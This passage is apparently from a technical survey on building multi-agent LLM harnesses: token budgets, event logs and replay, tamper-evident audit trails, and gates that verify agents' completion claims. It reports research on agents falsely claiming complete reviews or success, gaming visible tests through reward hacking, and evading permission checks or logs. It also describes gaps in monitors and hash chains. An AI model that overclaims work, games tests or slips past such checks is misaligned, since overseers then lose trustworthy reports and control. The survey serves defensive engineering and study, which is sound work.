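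Zhang warns that these counters may not match the number of requests the provider received or the amount it charged, because the runtime treats a model call and its retries as one logical call. The main tests measure task success and unauthorized actions, and they provide little evidence of how the accounting performs when many agents compete for one budget.

### A budget that a program can't copy

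A lock protects the budget only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan's Rust library turns some mistakes of this kind into compile errors. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The library represents a budget as an affine type, which means the program can't copy a budget and can use it at most once.

Three operations consume the budgets they receive and return new ones. `spend` takes a budget and an amount, and returns what is left. `split` turns one budget into two that add up to the original. `merge` combines two budgets into one. Khan's library counts money, but tokens would work in the same way:

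```rust
let (rest, share) = budget.split(30_000)?;        // `budget` is now gone
let worker = tokio::spawn(audit(files, share));   // the worker owns `share`
let unused = worker.await??;                      // it returns what it didn't spend
let budget = rest.merge(unused);
```

After the first line, the orchestrator can't spend from the original budget, because the program no longer has it. After the second, the orchestrator can't spend the worker's share either. The compiler rejected all three Rust versions of the racy program that Khan wrote: one gave the same budget to two workers, one tried to copy the budget, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it.

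A stricter design, a linear type, would require the program to use every budget exactly once. Khan decided against it because a function that stops on an error would then need extra code to dispose of its budget. With an affine type, the program can drop the budget. This can't cause an overrun, but the rest of the run can't use the remaining tokens. If an audit worker crashes with 18,000 tokens left, the orchestrator can't reassign them as it could after a normal finish.

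Khan tested the race by running three Claude Haiku 4.5 agents at once against a shared cap. In all but one version of the program, each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The harness estimated 31 units per call. Each version ran 30 times.

| Version | Cap | Agents allowed to call | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
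| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Khan's abstract reports three disciplined versions with no overruns, but the full results list these four. The last one had a low total because it used a much shorter prompt. As in Khan's comparison of single agents, the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical, so they show how the mechanism works rather than how often such races occur in practice. The racy program exceeded the cap only when three calls added up to more than the cap, so the same faulty code would have appeared safe with a cap of 100.

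The locked Python program respected the cap just as well as the Rust programs, so the advantage of the affine type is that it catches the mistake before the program runs. The table also shows that cautious estimates can leave budget unused. A cap of 60 could have covered two calls, but two estimates of 31 did not fit. Splitting the budget was worse, because each agent received 20 units, too few to make a call. A shared pool uses more of the budget, but a fast agent can take most of it. When Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust agent framework, four agents sharing a $0.05 pool spent $0.04 in total, but one made 11 calls and another only 2.

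The type ensures that the program can't duplicate a budget, but the cap itself still depends on ordinary subtraction at run time. A program that compiles without errors can still overspend if the estimates are too low or the provider underreports usage. Khan also leaves open whether the guarantees still hold in the compiled program.

The protection has gaps inside the program too. Any code that can call the budget-creating function can make a new budget, so Khan restricts that function to an approved list of files. Rust allows "unsafe" code that bypasses the compiler's checks, and an outside library containing such code could forge a budget. Every model call also has to go through a function that requires a budget, because otherwise a developer can call the model without one.

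Few existing systems could adopt the type directly. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog uses Rust for its framework, and most of the incidents come from Python projects. A Python version of the library can mark a budget as used and raise an error if the program uses it again, but it can catch the reuse only at run time. The Rust type also works only within one process. If an orchestrator's workers run on several machines, they need a central service that grants reservations. Khan sketches such a service but has not built one for production use.

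### Searches that ask before they spend

The examples so far assume that a worker's next call is already determined. But a search procedure may have to generate many candidate answers, test them and go back to earlier ones, and the number of calls this will take isn't known in advance. *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025) proposes "oracular programming", in which a program leaves certain choices open and a separate search procedure settles them with the help of a language model.

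A search procedure in their system produces a stream of three kinds of messages. It uses Yield messages to deliver results, Barrier messages to request permission to spend an estimated amount, and Spent messages to report the amount actually used. Suppose an audit worker searches for a request that would get past an authentication check. Its search sends a Barrier for 4,000 tokens, and the code in charge approves it. The call uses 3,200 tokens, which the search reports in a Spent message, and it delivers the candidate request in a Yield message. At the next Barrier, the code in charge can approve again, stop the search, or pause it and resume later. If several branches run in parallel, it can refuse one and let the others continue.

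Programmers don't have to write these messages by hand. A function called `spend` attaches an estimate to a costly operation, and `withBudget` limits everything inside a stream. Limits can be nested, as in this simplified example:

```haskell
withBudget 10000 (parallel (withBudget 6000 searchA)
                           (withBudget 6000 searchB))
```

Either search can use up to 6,000 tokens, but together they can't exceed 10,000. This is the same as charging every ancestor, except that it happens automatically when the programmer puts one stream inside another.

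Laurent and Platzer sketch a proof that a stream never exceeds its limit if every estimate is high enough. If some estimates are too low, the overshoot is at most n × δ, where n is the largest number of operations running at once and δ is the largest error in a single estimate. Errors don't build up over a long run because each Spent message corrects the balance before the next request, leaving only the errors from calls still in progress. With three parallel calls, each using at most 500 tokens more than estimated, the total can exceed the limit by at most 1,500 tokens.

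The guarantee has one exception in the code. The function `collect` runs a stream to its end and returns the results as an ordinary list, so a programmer who uses it inside another stream loses track of what it spent. The evidence is also mostly theoretical. In one case study, an agent built with the system solved all 124 program-verification problems under a limit of $0.20 each, but spent only $0.0012 per problem on average, so the limit can hardly have mattered.

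### When a worker runs out

When a worker exhausts its budget, the simplest response is to halt it, which loses any findings it has not yet reported. Framework developers have often given little thought to this case. Khan's catalog quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK on what happens when an agent reaches its turn limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

A worker can instead return a partial result. Laurent and Platzer's `partial` function returns everything a search has found within its budget, the amount spent, and a continuation from which the search can resume. An audit worker could return its findings on three files and mark the fourth as unread. The orchestrator must keep that label, or the final report will imply that the unread file is safe.

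The worker can also request more tokens. The orchestrator might grant it 8,000 of the 28,000 in the pool, but a worker stuck in a loop will make the same request as one that is nearly finished. The orchestrator therefore needs evidence of progress, such as files audited since the last grant. If it reserves every extension from the common pool before the worker continues, a bad decision can waste the remaining tokens but can't raise the limit on the whole run.

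## Event logs: replay, recovery and audit

An orchestrator needs a record of what the run has already done to reassign unused tokens or replace a failed worker. An event log keeps that record on disk, so it survives a crash that would erase the program's variables. The harness appends an entry for each significant step and never changes earlier entries. In event sourcing, an established design in data systems, the log is the primary record, and the program computes the current state from it. Many other programs write logs for debugging and keep their state elsewhere.

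In the authentication audit, the first seven events might look like this. The three columns on the right show the state after each event.

| No. | Event | Files audited | Findings | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `run.started`: 12 files, budget 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `worker.started`: A, files 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `worker.started`: B, files 5–8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | `worker.started`: C, files 9–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
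| 5 | `worker.finished`: A, one finding, 12,000 tokens | 4 | 1 | 12,000 |
| 6 | `worker.failed`: B, 9,000 tokens | 4 | 1 | 21,000 |
| 7 | `worker.finished`: C, no findings, 21,000 tokens | 8 | 1 | 42,000 |

The orchestrator computes each row's state from the row above and the new event. Programmers call this repeated application of one function a fold:

```python
def apply(state, event):
    if event.type in ("worker.finished", "worker.failed"):
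        state.spent += event.tokens
    if event.type == "worker.finished":
        state.audited += event.files
        state.findings += event.findings
    return state

state = reduce(apply, log, State(audited=[], findings=[], spent=0))
```

If the orchestrator crashes after event 7, a new process can read the log from the start and rebuild the same state, with eight files audited, one finding and 58,000 tokens left. The log also shows that worker B failed on files 5–8, so the new process can assign them to another worker. The short audit script shown earlier would have hidden this failure.

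### Replaying recorded answers

A harness can restore totals and lists like these just by reading the events. But a workflow script also has a position in its code and values in its variables. To restore those, the harness can rerun the script from the beginning and supply the recorded result each time the script calls a worker or a tool. When the recorded results run out, the script is back where it stopped and continues with live calls.

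The harness can't rebuild the state by calling the model again, because the same prompt can produce a different answer. Worker A might report no findings the second time, and the rebuilt state would contradict later events in the run. Repeating the calls would also cost money. Rerunning tools can change the results too, because a file may have changed since the worker read it.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime that works this way. Small routines called behaviors wait for particular changes and respond by writing new events, sometimes after calling a model, without an orchestrator to assign the steps. The runtime folds the log into a graph of objects and the relations between them. Typical event types are `goal.created`, `behavior.started`, `object.created`, `llm.requested` and `llm.responded`. Each event contains an identifier, the actor that produced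 it, a timestamp and a `caused_by` field that points to the event that triggered it. A reviewer could follow these links from a finding in the audit back to the model call that produced it.

ActiveGraph saves each model response under a hash of the complete request. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes even slightly. When a behavior makes the same request during a replay, the runtime returns the saved response. For tools, the hash covers the tool's name and arguments. Two reads of the same file, one before an edit and one after, therefore have the same hash, so a replay also has to follow the order of the events.

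Recorded responses make a replay exact only if the surrounding code does the same thing every time. Nakajima therefore sets rules for behaviors:

- A behavior must not read the clock, generate random numbers or create its own unique identifiers. It gets these values from the event or the runtime.
- It must not read files or contact services except through the runtime's own model and tool functions.
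- It must not depend on global variables that can change between one call and the next.

Nothing enforces these rules when a developer writes the code. The runtime can detect violations later with a strict replay, which runs the behaviors again, compares the new events with the recorded ones and reports the first difference. The default is a permissive replay, which reuses the recorded events and calls the model only when a request has no saved response, for example because somebody edited a prompt. A behavior that reads the clock can pass a permissive replay and fail a strict one.

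ActiveGraph comes with an example that researches three companies for an investor. One run produced 671 events, including records of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced a byte-identical log. Both runs used prerecorded responses, so the match shows that the runtime is consistent, not that a live run would repeat itself. Nakajima does not claim that the design makes agents better at their tasks.

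The same log also lets a developer rewind or fork a run. To rewind a run, the harness replays only the events up to a chosen point, which shows the information the orchestrator had at that moment. A fork copies those events into a new log and continues from there with something changed. If a developer forks a 200-step run at step 150, the earlier responses come from the log, and only the steps from 150 onwards cost money. In the audit, a developer could fork the run after event 7 to compare two models on files 5–8 without paying again for the other eight files. ActiveGraph can then list the objects and relations that differ between the two runs.

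However, a fork copies the log but not the outside world, so both branches may open a pull request, and the files on disk may no longer match what the workers read before the fork. Rewinding doesn't undo external changes either, such as a pull request that the run has already opened.

Replay also takes longer as the log grows. ActiveGraph does not yet save intermediate states to start from, so it would have to replay a million-event run in full. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that operate for weeks. The runtime keeps its memory in ten append-only stores and, by default, loads at most the last 30 days of records when it starts.

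### Separating proposals from changes

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), a system for software projects, gives agents less authority than ActiveGraph, where behaviors write their own events. In ESAA, agents can't write to the project's files or to the log. They can only return a proposal in a fixed format, containing either file changes or a defect report. The orchestrator, an ordinary program, checks the proposal against a schema and the rules for that type of task. If the proposal passes, the orchestrator changes the files and records the events. It then computes a project summary, `roadmap.json`, from the log.

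The full vocabulary has 15 event types:

| Purpose | Event types |
|---|---|
| Starting and ending a run | `run.init`, `run.end` |
| Assigning work | `attempt.create`, `attempt.timeout`, `orchestrator.dispatch` |
| Receiving proposals | `agent.result`, `issue.report`, `output.rejected` |
| Applying changes | `orchestrator.file.write`, `orchestrator.view.mutate` |
| Tracking tasks | `task.create`, `task.update` |
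| Checking the summary | `verify.start`, `verify.ok`, `verify.fail` |

A finished task can't return to an earlier state. If somebody finds a defect in it, the orchestrator adds a new task to repair it, so the history of the first attempt stays intact.

To check the summary, the system replays the log, writes the resulting state in a standard form with its fields in alphabetical order, and hashes it. It then compares the hash with the one stored in `roadmap.json`. A mismatch means the summary and the log disagree. In the published pseudocode, the hash covers the list of tasks but not the contents of the project's files, so the check would still pass if someone edited the source code directly.

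dos Santos Filho tried the design on two projects. The first, a simple web page, had 9 tasks and 49 events. The second was a clinical dashboard on which four agents, using models from three companies, worked for about 15 hours. Its log had 86 events, and 31 of its 50 tasks were complete at the time of the analysis. The hashes matched in both projects. The orchestrator never had to reject a proposal, so the case studies provide no evidence of how well rejection works. They also don't measure the quality of the software. There is one small discrepancy in the second project, whose log contains only 30 completion events. The event that set up the project may already have marked one task as done.

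The second project used only five event types, mainly to record agents claiming and completing tasks. dos Santos Filho argues that readers can infer the omitted events, such as file writes, from this sequence. That works when nothing goes wrong, but if the orchestrator crashes after an agent has claimed a task, the shorter log doesn't show whether the agent had already changed any files.

### A crash between an action and its record

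Suppose a replacement worker finishes files 5–8 in the audit, and the orchestrator calls the code-hosting service to open a pull request. The service opens it, but the orchestrator crashes before recording the result. If the log contains only results, a replay ends at the worker's report, and the orchestrator then opens a duplicate pull request.

The orchestrator can reduce this risk by recording its intention before it sends the request:

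```
10  pr.requested   branch "auth-fix", key "audit-17-event-10"
    (the service opens the pull request; the orchestrator crashes)
11  pr.opened      never written
```

After a restart, the log contains a request without a result, so the pull request may already exist. But the log would be the same if the orchestrator had crashed just before sending the request, so any rule based on the log alone must treat the two cases alike. Sending the request again creates a duplicate if the pull request already exists, while not sending it leaves the developer without a pull request if the original request was never sent.

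Recording more events doesn't solve this, because the log and the hosting service are separate systems, and a crash can always happen after one has changed but before the other has. An event log can therefore ensure that the orchestrator notices an action whose outcome is uncertain, but it can't by itself guarantee that an external action happens exactly once.

The order of logging and execution matters. *LogAct* (2026) describes a system that writes every action to a shared log before executing it. Dos Santos Filho states the same principle for irreversible effects, yet ESAA's published sequence changes the files first and then appends the events. A crash between those steps leaves changes that are missing from the log. Repeating the file change is harmless if it writes a complete file, but applying the same patch twice can fail or damage the file.

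A restarted orchestrator can also check the service for the pull request and resend the request only if it isn't there. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), this works if the effect of the first request is visible when the orchestrator checks. If the first request is still waiting in a queue, the orchestrator finds nothing and sends a second one, and the service then carries out both. The paper proves that no strategy based only on such checks can guarantee a single execution when effects can arrive late. It also counts a duplicate as an error even if the agent later reverses it, since a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

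An idempotency key solves this if the service supports it. The orchestrator attaches the key from event 10 to every attempt. The service performs at most one action for each key and answers any repeat with the original result. The orchestrator can then resend the request until it receives an answer, and a delayed first attempt that arrives later has no further effect. The orchestrator must use the same key after a restart, which is another reason to record the intention first. If a service doesn't support these keys but refuses a second pull request from the same branch, a branch name recorded in event 10 can serve the same purpose.

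Recovery is harder when the agent writes code that performs several actions at once. If the code fails halfway, the agent usually rewrites it and continues, so the second attempt may not contain the same requests as the first. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied such cases in recorded runs of agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They sampled 200 possible cases from ten models and confirmed from the database that some actions had taken effect before the failure in 145 of them. In 30 of the 143 cases whose outcome they could determine, the recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimated a rate of 24.6%.

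Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an earlier effect, which idempotency keys could often prevent. The others deleted a user's data or performed a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product. A key would not stop those, because it only blocks repeated actions. Trofimov and Novikov also tested a rule that searches for repeated calls, which found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm. After a partial failure, an orchestrator therefore has to compare the outside state with the task as well as check the log for duplicates.

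### Watching a run as it happens

People and programs can also read the log while the run continues. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime that developers embed in a larger application, called the host. The runtime sends the host a live stream of events about permissions, tool calls and workers. Every tool call that runs must produce three events in a fixed order:

```
decision  →  start  →  end
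```

The decision event records whether the runtime's policy allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person. The end event records whether the tool completed its work or failed. A denied or cancelled call must also have a decision and a final "cancelled" outcome, and it must not look like a successful execution. Each call has a fixed identifier, so a monitor can group the call's events and look for missing ones.

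| Events for one call | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Decision and start, no end | The tool is still running, or it crashed |
| Decision to allow, no start | The call is still waiting, or the run stopped first |
| Start, no decision | The call bypassed the permission check, or an event is missing |
| End, no start | An event is missing or arrived out of order |

The monitor also needs a time limit to distinguish a slow tool from a crashed one. In Brady's test of Springdrift, a comparison of this kind revealed a bug. The agent, which has tools for inspecting its own logs, detected a mismatch between its overall statistics and the records of individual work cycles. The runtime had failed to write the final record for some cycles.

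This method works only for calls that leave at least one event. In Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, the runtime returns an error for a malformed tool call before reaching the step that records a decision, so an agent could make many malformed calls without leaving any decision events. Jin and colleagues illustrate the design with three example applications but do not measure how completely the runtime records events or how much it slows an agent down.

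Tool results can contain passwords or customer data, so Agentao redacts events before passing them to the host. A redacted stream is enough for matching start events with end events, but a harness can't replay a run from it, because replay needs the exact responses. The operator therefore needs a complete log as well, with restricted access. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes short records, mostly identifiers, labels and hashes, that point to the full content in a separate store. An auditor with access to that store can recompute a hash to confirm that the content matches the record.

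In Agentao, the user or the host can also cancel a turn, a single tool call or a background worker. The runtime passes the cancellation to tools that support it and writes an end event so that the call doesn't still appear to be running. Tools that don't support cancellation may continue, and cancelling doesn't undo effects that have already occurred.

An observer can stop only actions that take long enough to interrupt. Someone who notices a worker reading the wrong files has time to stop it, but opening a pull request may take less than a second. For such actions, the system has to pause between recording the intended action and executing it. *LogAct* uses this pause to run configurable safety checks on every logged action. It reports that the overhead is low compared with the time the model and the actions take.

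### Detecting altered records

Anyone with write access to an ordinary file can change its existing entries, so a log kept in one is append-only by convention. If someone changed event 6 in the audit from `worker.failed` to `worker.finished`, a replay would count files 5–8 as audited. ESAA's check might miss the change, because whoever edited the log could also recompute the summary and its hash.

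A hash chain makes simple edits detectable. In the version described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each entry contains the hash of the entry before it and a hash of its own:

```
hashₙ = SHA-256(eventₙ, hashₙ₋₁)
```

Each event in the log stores its own hash, computed with the standard hash function SHA-256, and a copy of the previous event's hash. The first event uses a fixed starting value in place of that copy. If somebody changes event 6, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. If they also correct that hash, it no longer matches the copy in event 7. A short program can recompute the chain from the start and report the first event that doesn't match.

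However, a person who controls the whole file can recompute every hash after the edit. They can also delete the last few events, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. To detect either change, the operator has to store the latest hash somewhere this person can't change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several ways to do so. A signature protects the hash as long as the signing key stays secret. A public transparency log or a timestamping service requires trust in whoever runs it, while a blockchain has to remain in operation. None of these protects events the harness has written since the operator last stored a hash.

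Integrity checks on event logs add little running time. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 chained events per second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds per event. This was 93 times as long as adding an entry to a plain list, but still negligible next to a model call. *Agent Flight Recorder* measured about 48 microseconds per event, with storage rising from 272 to 512 bytes. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits systems that combine several models, measured a median of 0.24 milliseconds per request for recording and 0.41 milliseconds for linking the records by hash. These times are all far below a second, but they can't be used to rank the projects because each measured its own software in its own way. Scanning the content of an action is slower. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median of 8.3 milliseconds for one scanner, and some checks need an additional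 model call.

Storage needs depend mainly on how much content the operator keeps. At 512 bytes per event, a run with a thousand events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte. These figures do not include the full prompts, responses and files that replay requires. ESAA's log of 86 events took up about 15 KB, while one Springdrift agent's stores reached 41.3 MB after 19 days of operation.

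### What a proof of log integrity covers

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the harness recorded everything it should have. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) addresses this with a mathematical proof about an architecture called Agentic Redux. Developers derive its agents' roles and limits from an ontology, which is a formal description of the things, processes and rules in a field such as medical billing.

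Agents in this architecture can only propose changes to a shared state. A central program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, calculates what the state would be after the change and checks it against a list of rules. It then approves the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person. Sterling's Audit Log Integrity theorem has five parts:

- Every approval adds an entry with the correct action and time.
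- Every rejection or referral adds an entry that also names the first rule the proposal failed and the reason.
- No other step in the system changes the log.
- The system never changes or removes existing entries.
- Each decision adds exactly one entry.

The theorem holds even if an agent is malicious or follows instructions an attacker hid in a file, because agents have no operation that writes to the log. Approval entries don't contain the new state, but Sterling's update function is deterministic, so an auditor who has the starting state can compute every later state by applying the approved actions in order.

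A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs. Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions and considers the current proofs sound. The argument for this theorem is short enough to check by hand. Only three rules in the formal system add to the log, one for each possible decision, and each adds a single entry.

The theorem describes a formal model in which no other rule can change the log. In a real system, the log is in memory or on a disk, where other software may be able to change it. Sterling explicitly leaves out the harness, the confidentiality of the log and the accurate recording of outside information. In the authentication audit, the theorem would guarantee an entry for the decision to approve the pull request, but not that the hosting service opened it. It also would not cover a worker that used the command line to open a pull request without proposing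 it. If a worker runs a script that contacts twenty services, the harness may record only one tool call.

Human decisions also complicate the guarantee. When the meta-agent refers a proposal to a person, that person becomes a second writer to the log and may approve a change that breaks the rules, although the decision must still have the standard format. Sterling's extended proof assumes that all other activity stops until the person decides, so that the decision applies to the current state. That is realistic for a doctor reviewing one patient's case, but it would leave an orchestrator's many parallel workers idle.

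A faulty or compromised writer can also record false information in valid entries. In Springdrift, a faulty tool put workers' questions for the human operator in the channel for the operator's own messages. The main agent then treated the questions as instructions from the operator, and the logs recorded them as ordinary user input. A hash chain would have preserved the wrong attribution without revealing the error. According to Brady, the agent itself noticed the unusual conversations and traced them to the tool, which he then replaced. The case comes from one agent with one operator, and Brady chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how reliably an agent would find such faults.

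Even an accurate log may be too long for anyone to read. The Springdrift agent produced 24,035 entries in its main activity log in 19 days, which would take a person about 67 hours to read at ten seconds per entry. Brady shows that the logs are enough to reconstruct one 56-second cycle, with its six model calls and five tool calls, but a reviewer first has to know which cycle to examine. Filters and `caused_by` links can narrow the search. A program can also easily find files that no worker finished auditing, but it is much harder to tell from the log whether a worker that reported four safe files had examined them properly.

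## Checking results before they are accepted

Even with a complete event log, an orchestrator has to decide whether to believe a worker that says its four files are safe. Agents often report work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and a file counted as covered if the agent had read at least one line of it.

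Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs, with 409 reports claiming a complete review and 213 not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate to workers, coverage improved, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. The coverage figures come directly from the tool records, while another model classified the wording of the reports.

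*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success when they had failed. In simulated customer service, agents did so in 45% of failures for airlines and 47% for shops. In telecom support, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, agents did so in only 3% of failures. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, so the independent check isn't necessarily the cause of the lower rate.

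### Separating the claim from the verdict

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a worker can only propose that a task is complete, and a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier has read-only access, so it can't repair the work it is judging. The system fails closed, meaning that it blocks the claim if the evidence is weak or out of date, the task has no clear owner, or the check did not run. The orchestrator also can't turn a worker's report of "partial" into a claim of completion.

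The published data don't show how well this gate works. Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in success, but a gate that admitted every claim would have had an even higher success rate. The figure counts checks rather than completed tasks. Almost 98% of the data came from one high-volume source, and only 17 events came from production.

Nguyen and Tran also ran a second checker that could give advice but not block anything. None of its 1,526 "safe to proceed" predictions was a false success, but only 2 of its 518 block predictions were correct, so they kept it advisory.

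Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, keep two separate records of progress. The agent writes a claimed state, while only the orchestrator can write the authoritative state that determines which stage comes next. Between the two is a validator, an ordinary program that checks the files each stage should have produced. The agent receives only the instructions and tools for the current stage, so it can't skip ahead. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

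```python
for stage in stages:
    missing = []
    for attempt in range(1 + max_retries):
        claim = run_agent(stage.prompt, missing, tools=stage.tools)
        missing = validate(claim, files_on_disk(stage))
        if not missing:
            break
    else:                                  # every attempt failed
        raise GateFailed(stage, missing)
    authoritative_state.advance(stage)     # the agent can't write this
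```

Huang and colleagues tested the design on a security audit of compiled software with a hidden flaw that let attackers bypass authentication. To find the flaw, an agent had to convert the program back into readable files and then analyse the right one.

| Scheme | Minutes | Files converted | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 34.7 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Workflow without gates | 55.1 | 0 | 0 | No |
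| Workflow with gates that rely on the agent's report | 79.8 | 25,232 | 19 | No |
| StateGate | 66.5 | 178 | 178 | Yes |

The third row shows how a gate can fail when the agent supplies its own evidence. However, the comparison covers one task with one result per scheme, and the schemes differ in several ways. StateGate's full coverage applies to only 178 files. A coverage check needs a list that the worker can't shorten, such as the twelve file names that the orchestrator recorded at the start of the authentication audit.

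Huang and colleagues also argue that agents comply reliably with rules enforced by a program, however long the context becomes. In their formula, a run with m checks complies with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ, where δ is the chance that a single judgment fails, so compliance is certain only if δ is zero. With 20 checks and a failure rate of 1%, the probability of compliance falls to 82%. To find gates that never reject anything, their software damages sample files and checks that the matching gate reports an error.

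### A verifier for each level of the task

ReAct is a common agent loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose adding a layer of verification to it, and require every verification act to meet four conditions:

- **Externality:** the verdict comes from a component other than the one that did the work.
- **Authority:** the controlling program enforces the verdict, so the agent can't ignore it.
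- **Pairing:** each verifier checks one level of the specification, so a rejection shows where the fault arose.
- **Bounded termination:** each level allows a limited number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

The pairing comes from the V-model in software engineering, which matches each stage of design with a stage of testing. Afoud and Wu use three levels, which could apply to the authentication audit as follows:

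| Specification level | Paired verifier | Example in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| L1: what would satisfy the request | R3: acceptance | The final report gives a result for all twelve files |
| L2: the subtasks and how they fit together | R2: integration | The workers' reports cover different files and agree on which function checks logins |
| L3: one step, with its tool and expected result | R1: unit | The tool returned the file that the worker requested |

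If R1 rejects a result, the agent repeats one step. If R2 rejects it, the planner divides the work again but keeps any results that don't depend on the faulty division. In one test question, the second step of a plan returned a person's name, and the third step treated that name as a region. Both steps passed their own checks, and only the middle level, which checks how steps fit together, could have caught the mistake.

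Their pilot study did not include this middle level. It consisted of 47 runs in five configurations, with five difficult questions that each required several searches. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, filled every role. Neither a plain agent nor an agent with a planner answered correctly in any of its ten runs, and all 20 runs ended at a step cap or the provider's token limit. A version with programmed checks answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Adding a planner to that version reduced the score to one of ten, and adding model judges as well gave four of seven.

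The contrast between zero and eight correct answers overstates the evidence for verification. The successful version's second pass repeated its first exactly, so its eight correct answers cover only four of the five questions. It also had three "guards" that controlled the loop without judging results. One returned a stored result with a warning when the agent repeated an action, which may have been enough to stop the endless repetition that ruined the plain agent's runs. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this confound. They also say that the version with a planner repeated its first pass exactly, but two identical passes would give an even number of correct answers, and they report a total of one.

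The pilot suggests that simple checks are a good place to start. Programmed checks rejected 24 results without any extra model calls, and 8 of those rejections led to a corrected answer. Model judges rejected three results, one of which was then corrected. In that case, the agent had submitted a literal placeholder as its answer, and Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line program to catch the same mistake. They recommend using a judge during development and turning the errors it repeatedly finds into programmed checks. The pilot can't show whether the checks catch plausible errors, because no configuration produced a confident wrong answer.

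### Tests that agents can satisfy without doing the task

Tests, type checkers and schema checks take few resources to run, give repeatable results and are unaffected by confident wording, though schema checks examine only the form of the data. Any of these checks will accept a wrong result that meets its conditions, and an agent may try to meet those conditions rather than do the task.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures this problem with two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which tests individual features, but not the second, which combines those features as a real user would. Frontier agents pass nearly all the visible tests and do worse on the hidden ones. The gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Some of the gap may come from ordinary bugs in how features interact, since an agent can fail a hidden test without trying to game the visible ones.

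A faulty test can cause an acceptance check to reject every correct solution and accept only cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbid agents to alter the tests or write special cases for them, and tell them to report a task they can't complete as specified. Agents can therefore pass the faulty test only by cheating, for example with code that returns the wrong value for that one input. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that frontier coding models vary in whether and how often they exploit tests, so an operator can't assume that one model's record applies to another.

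Hiding some tests from the worker makes this kind of gaming harder. The worker also shouldn't be able to edit the tests, and a check on its tool calls can block such edits.

### Comparing a claim with evidence

A verifier can also compare what an agent claims with what it did. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested two verifiers on 450 labelled runs of agents that used simulated phone apps. When a model judged the runs by itself, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. The other verifier compared each change the agent made with a list of required changes. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of all correct runs. However, human annotators had written the list in advance, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer yet.

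The developer in the authentication audit doesn't know which files are unsafe, but the event log records which lines each worker read. A program can use the log to reject a report that covers an unread file, as Smyth and colleagues did in their measurements.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, use evidence to control which conclusions an agent can report. Before any checks begin, the system fixes the combinations of facts that would justify each conclusion, called evidence routes. A program then keeps a ledger in which every fact is true, false or unknown. In the audit, the conclusion "file 6 is safe" might have two routes:

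```
route 1:  a worker has read all of file 6
          AND every request handler in it calls the login check
route 2:  the server settings require a login for every address in file 6
```

The program does not report the conclusion until one route is complete. The routes are fixed in advance, so the agent can't lower the standard after a check fails. The ledger also shows which facts are still worth checking. For example, if one handler lacks a login check, route 1 fails, but the worker can still examine the server settings.

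Khosravi and Huo tested the system on 480 tasks based on public records, such as security reports and drug recalls. An agent that could see the rules and its own ledger, but had no gate, reported conclusions that the records didn't support in 26.7% of tasks. With the gate, the rate fell to zero, which was guaranteed because the same rules controlled the gate and scored the answers.

The gate, which blocks unsupported claims, lowered the average score for supported conclusions from 38.0 to 30.1 out of 100 when used alone, because agents often stopped before they had enough evidence for a stronger conclusion. Directing them to the remaining checks raised the score to 45.5. When the program also ran those checks itself, the score reached 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks.

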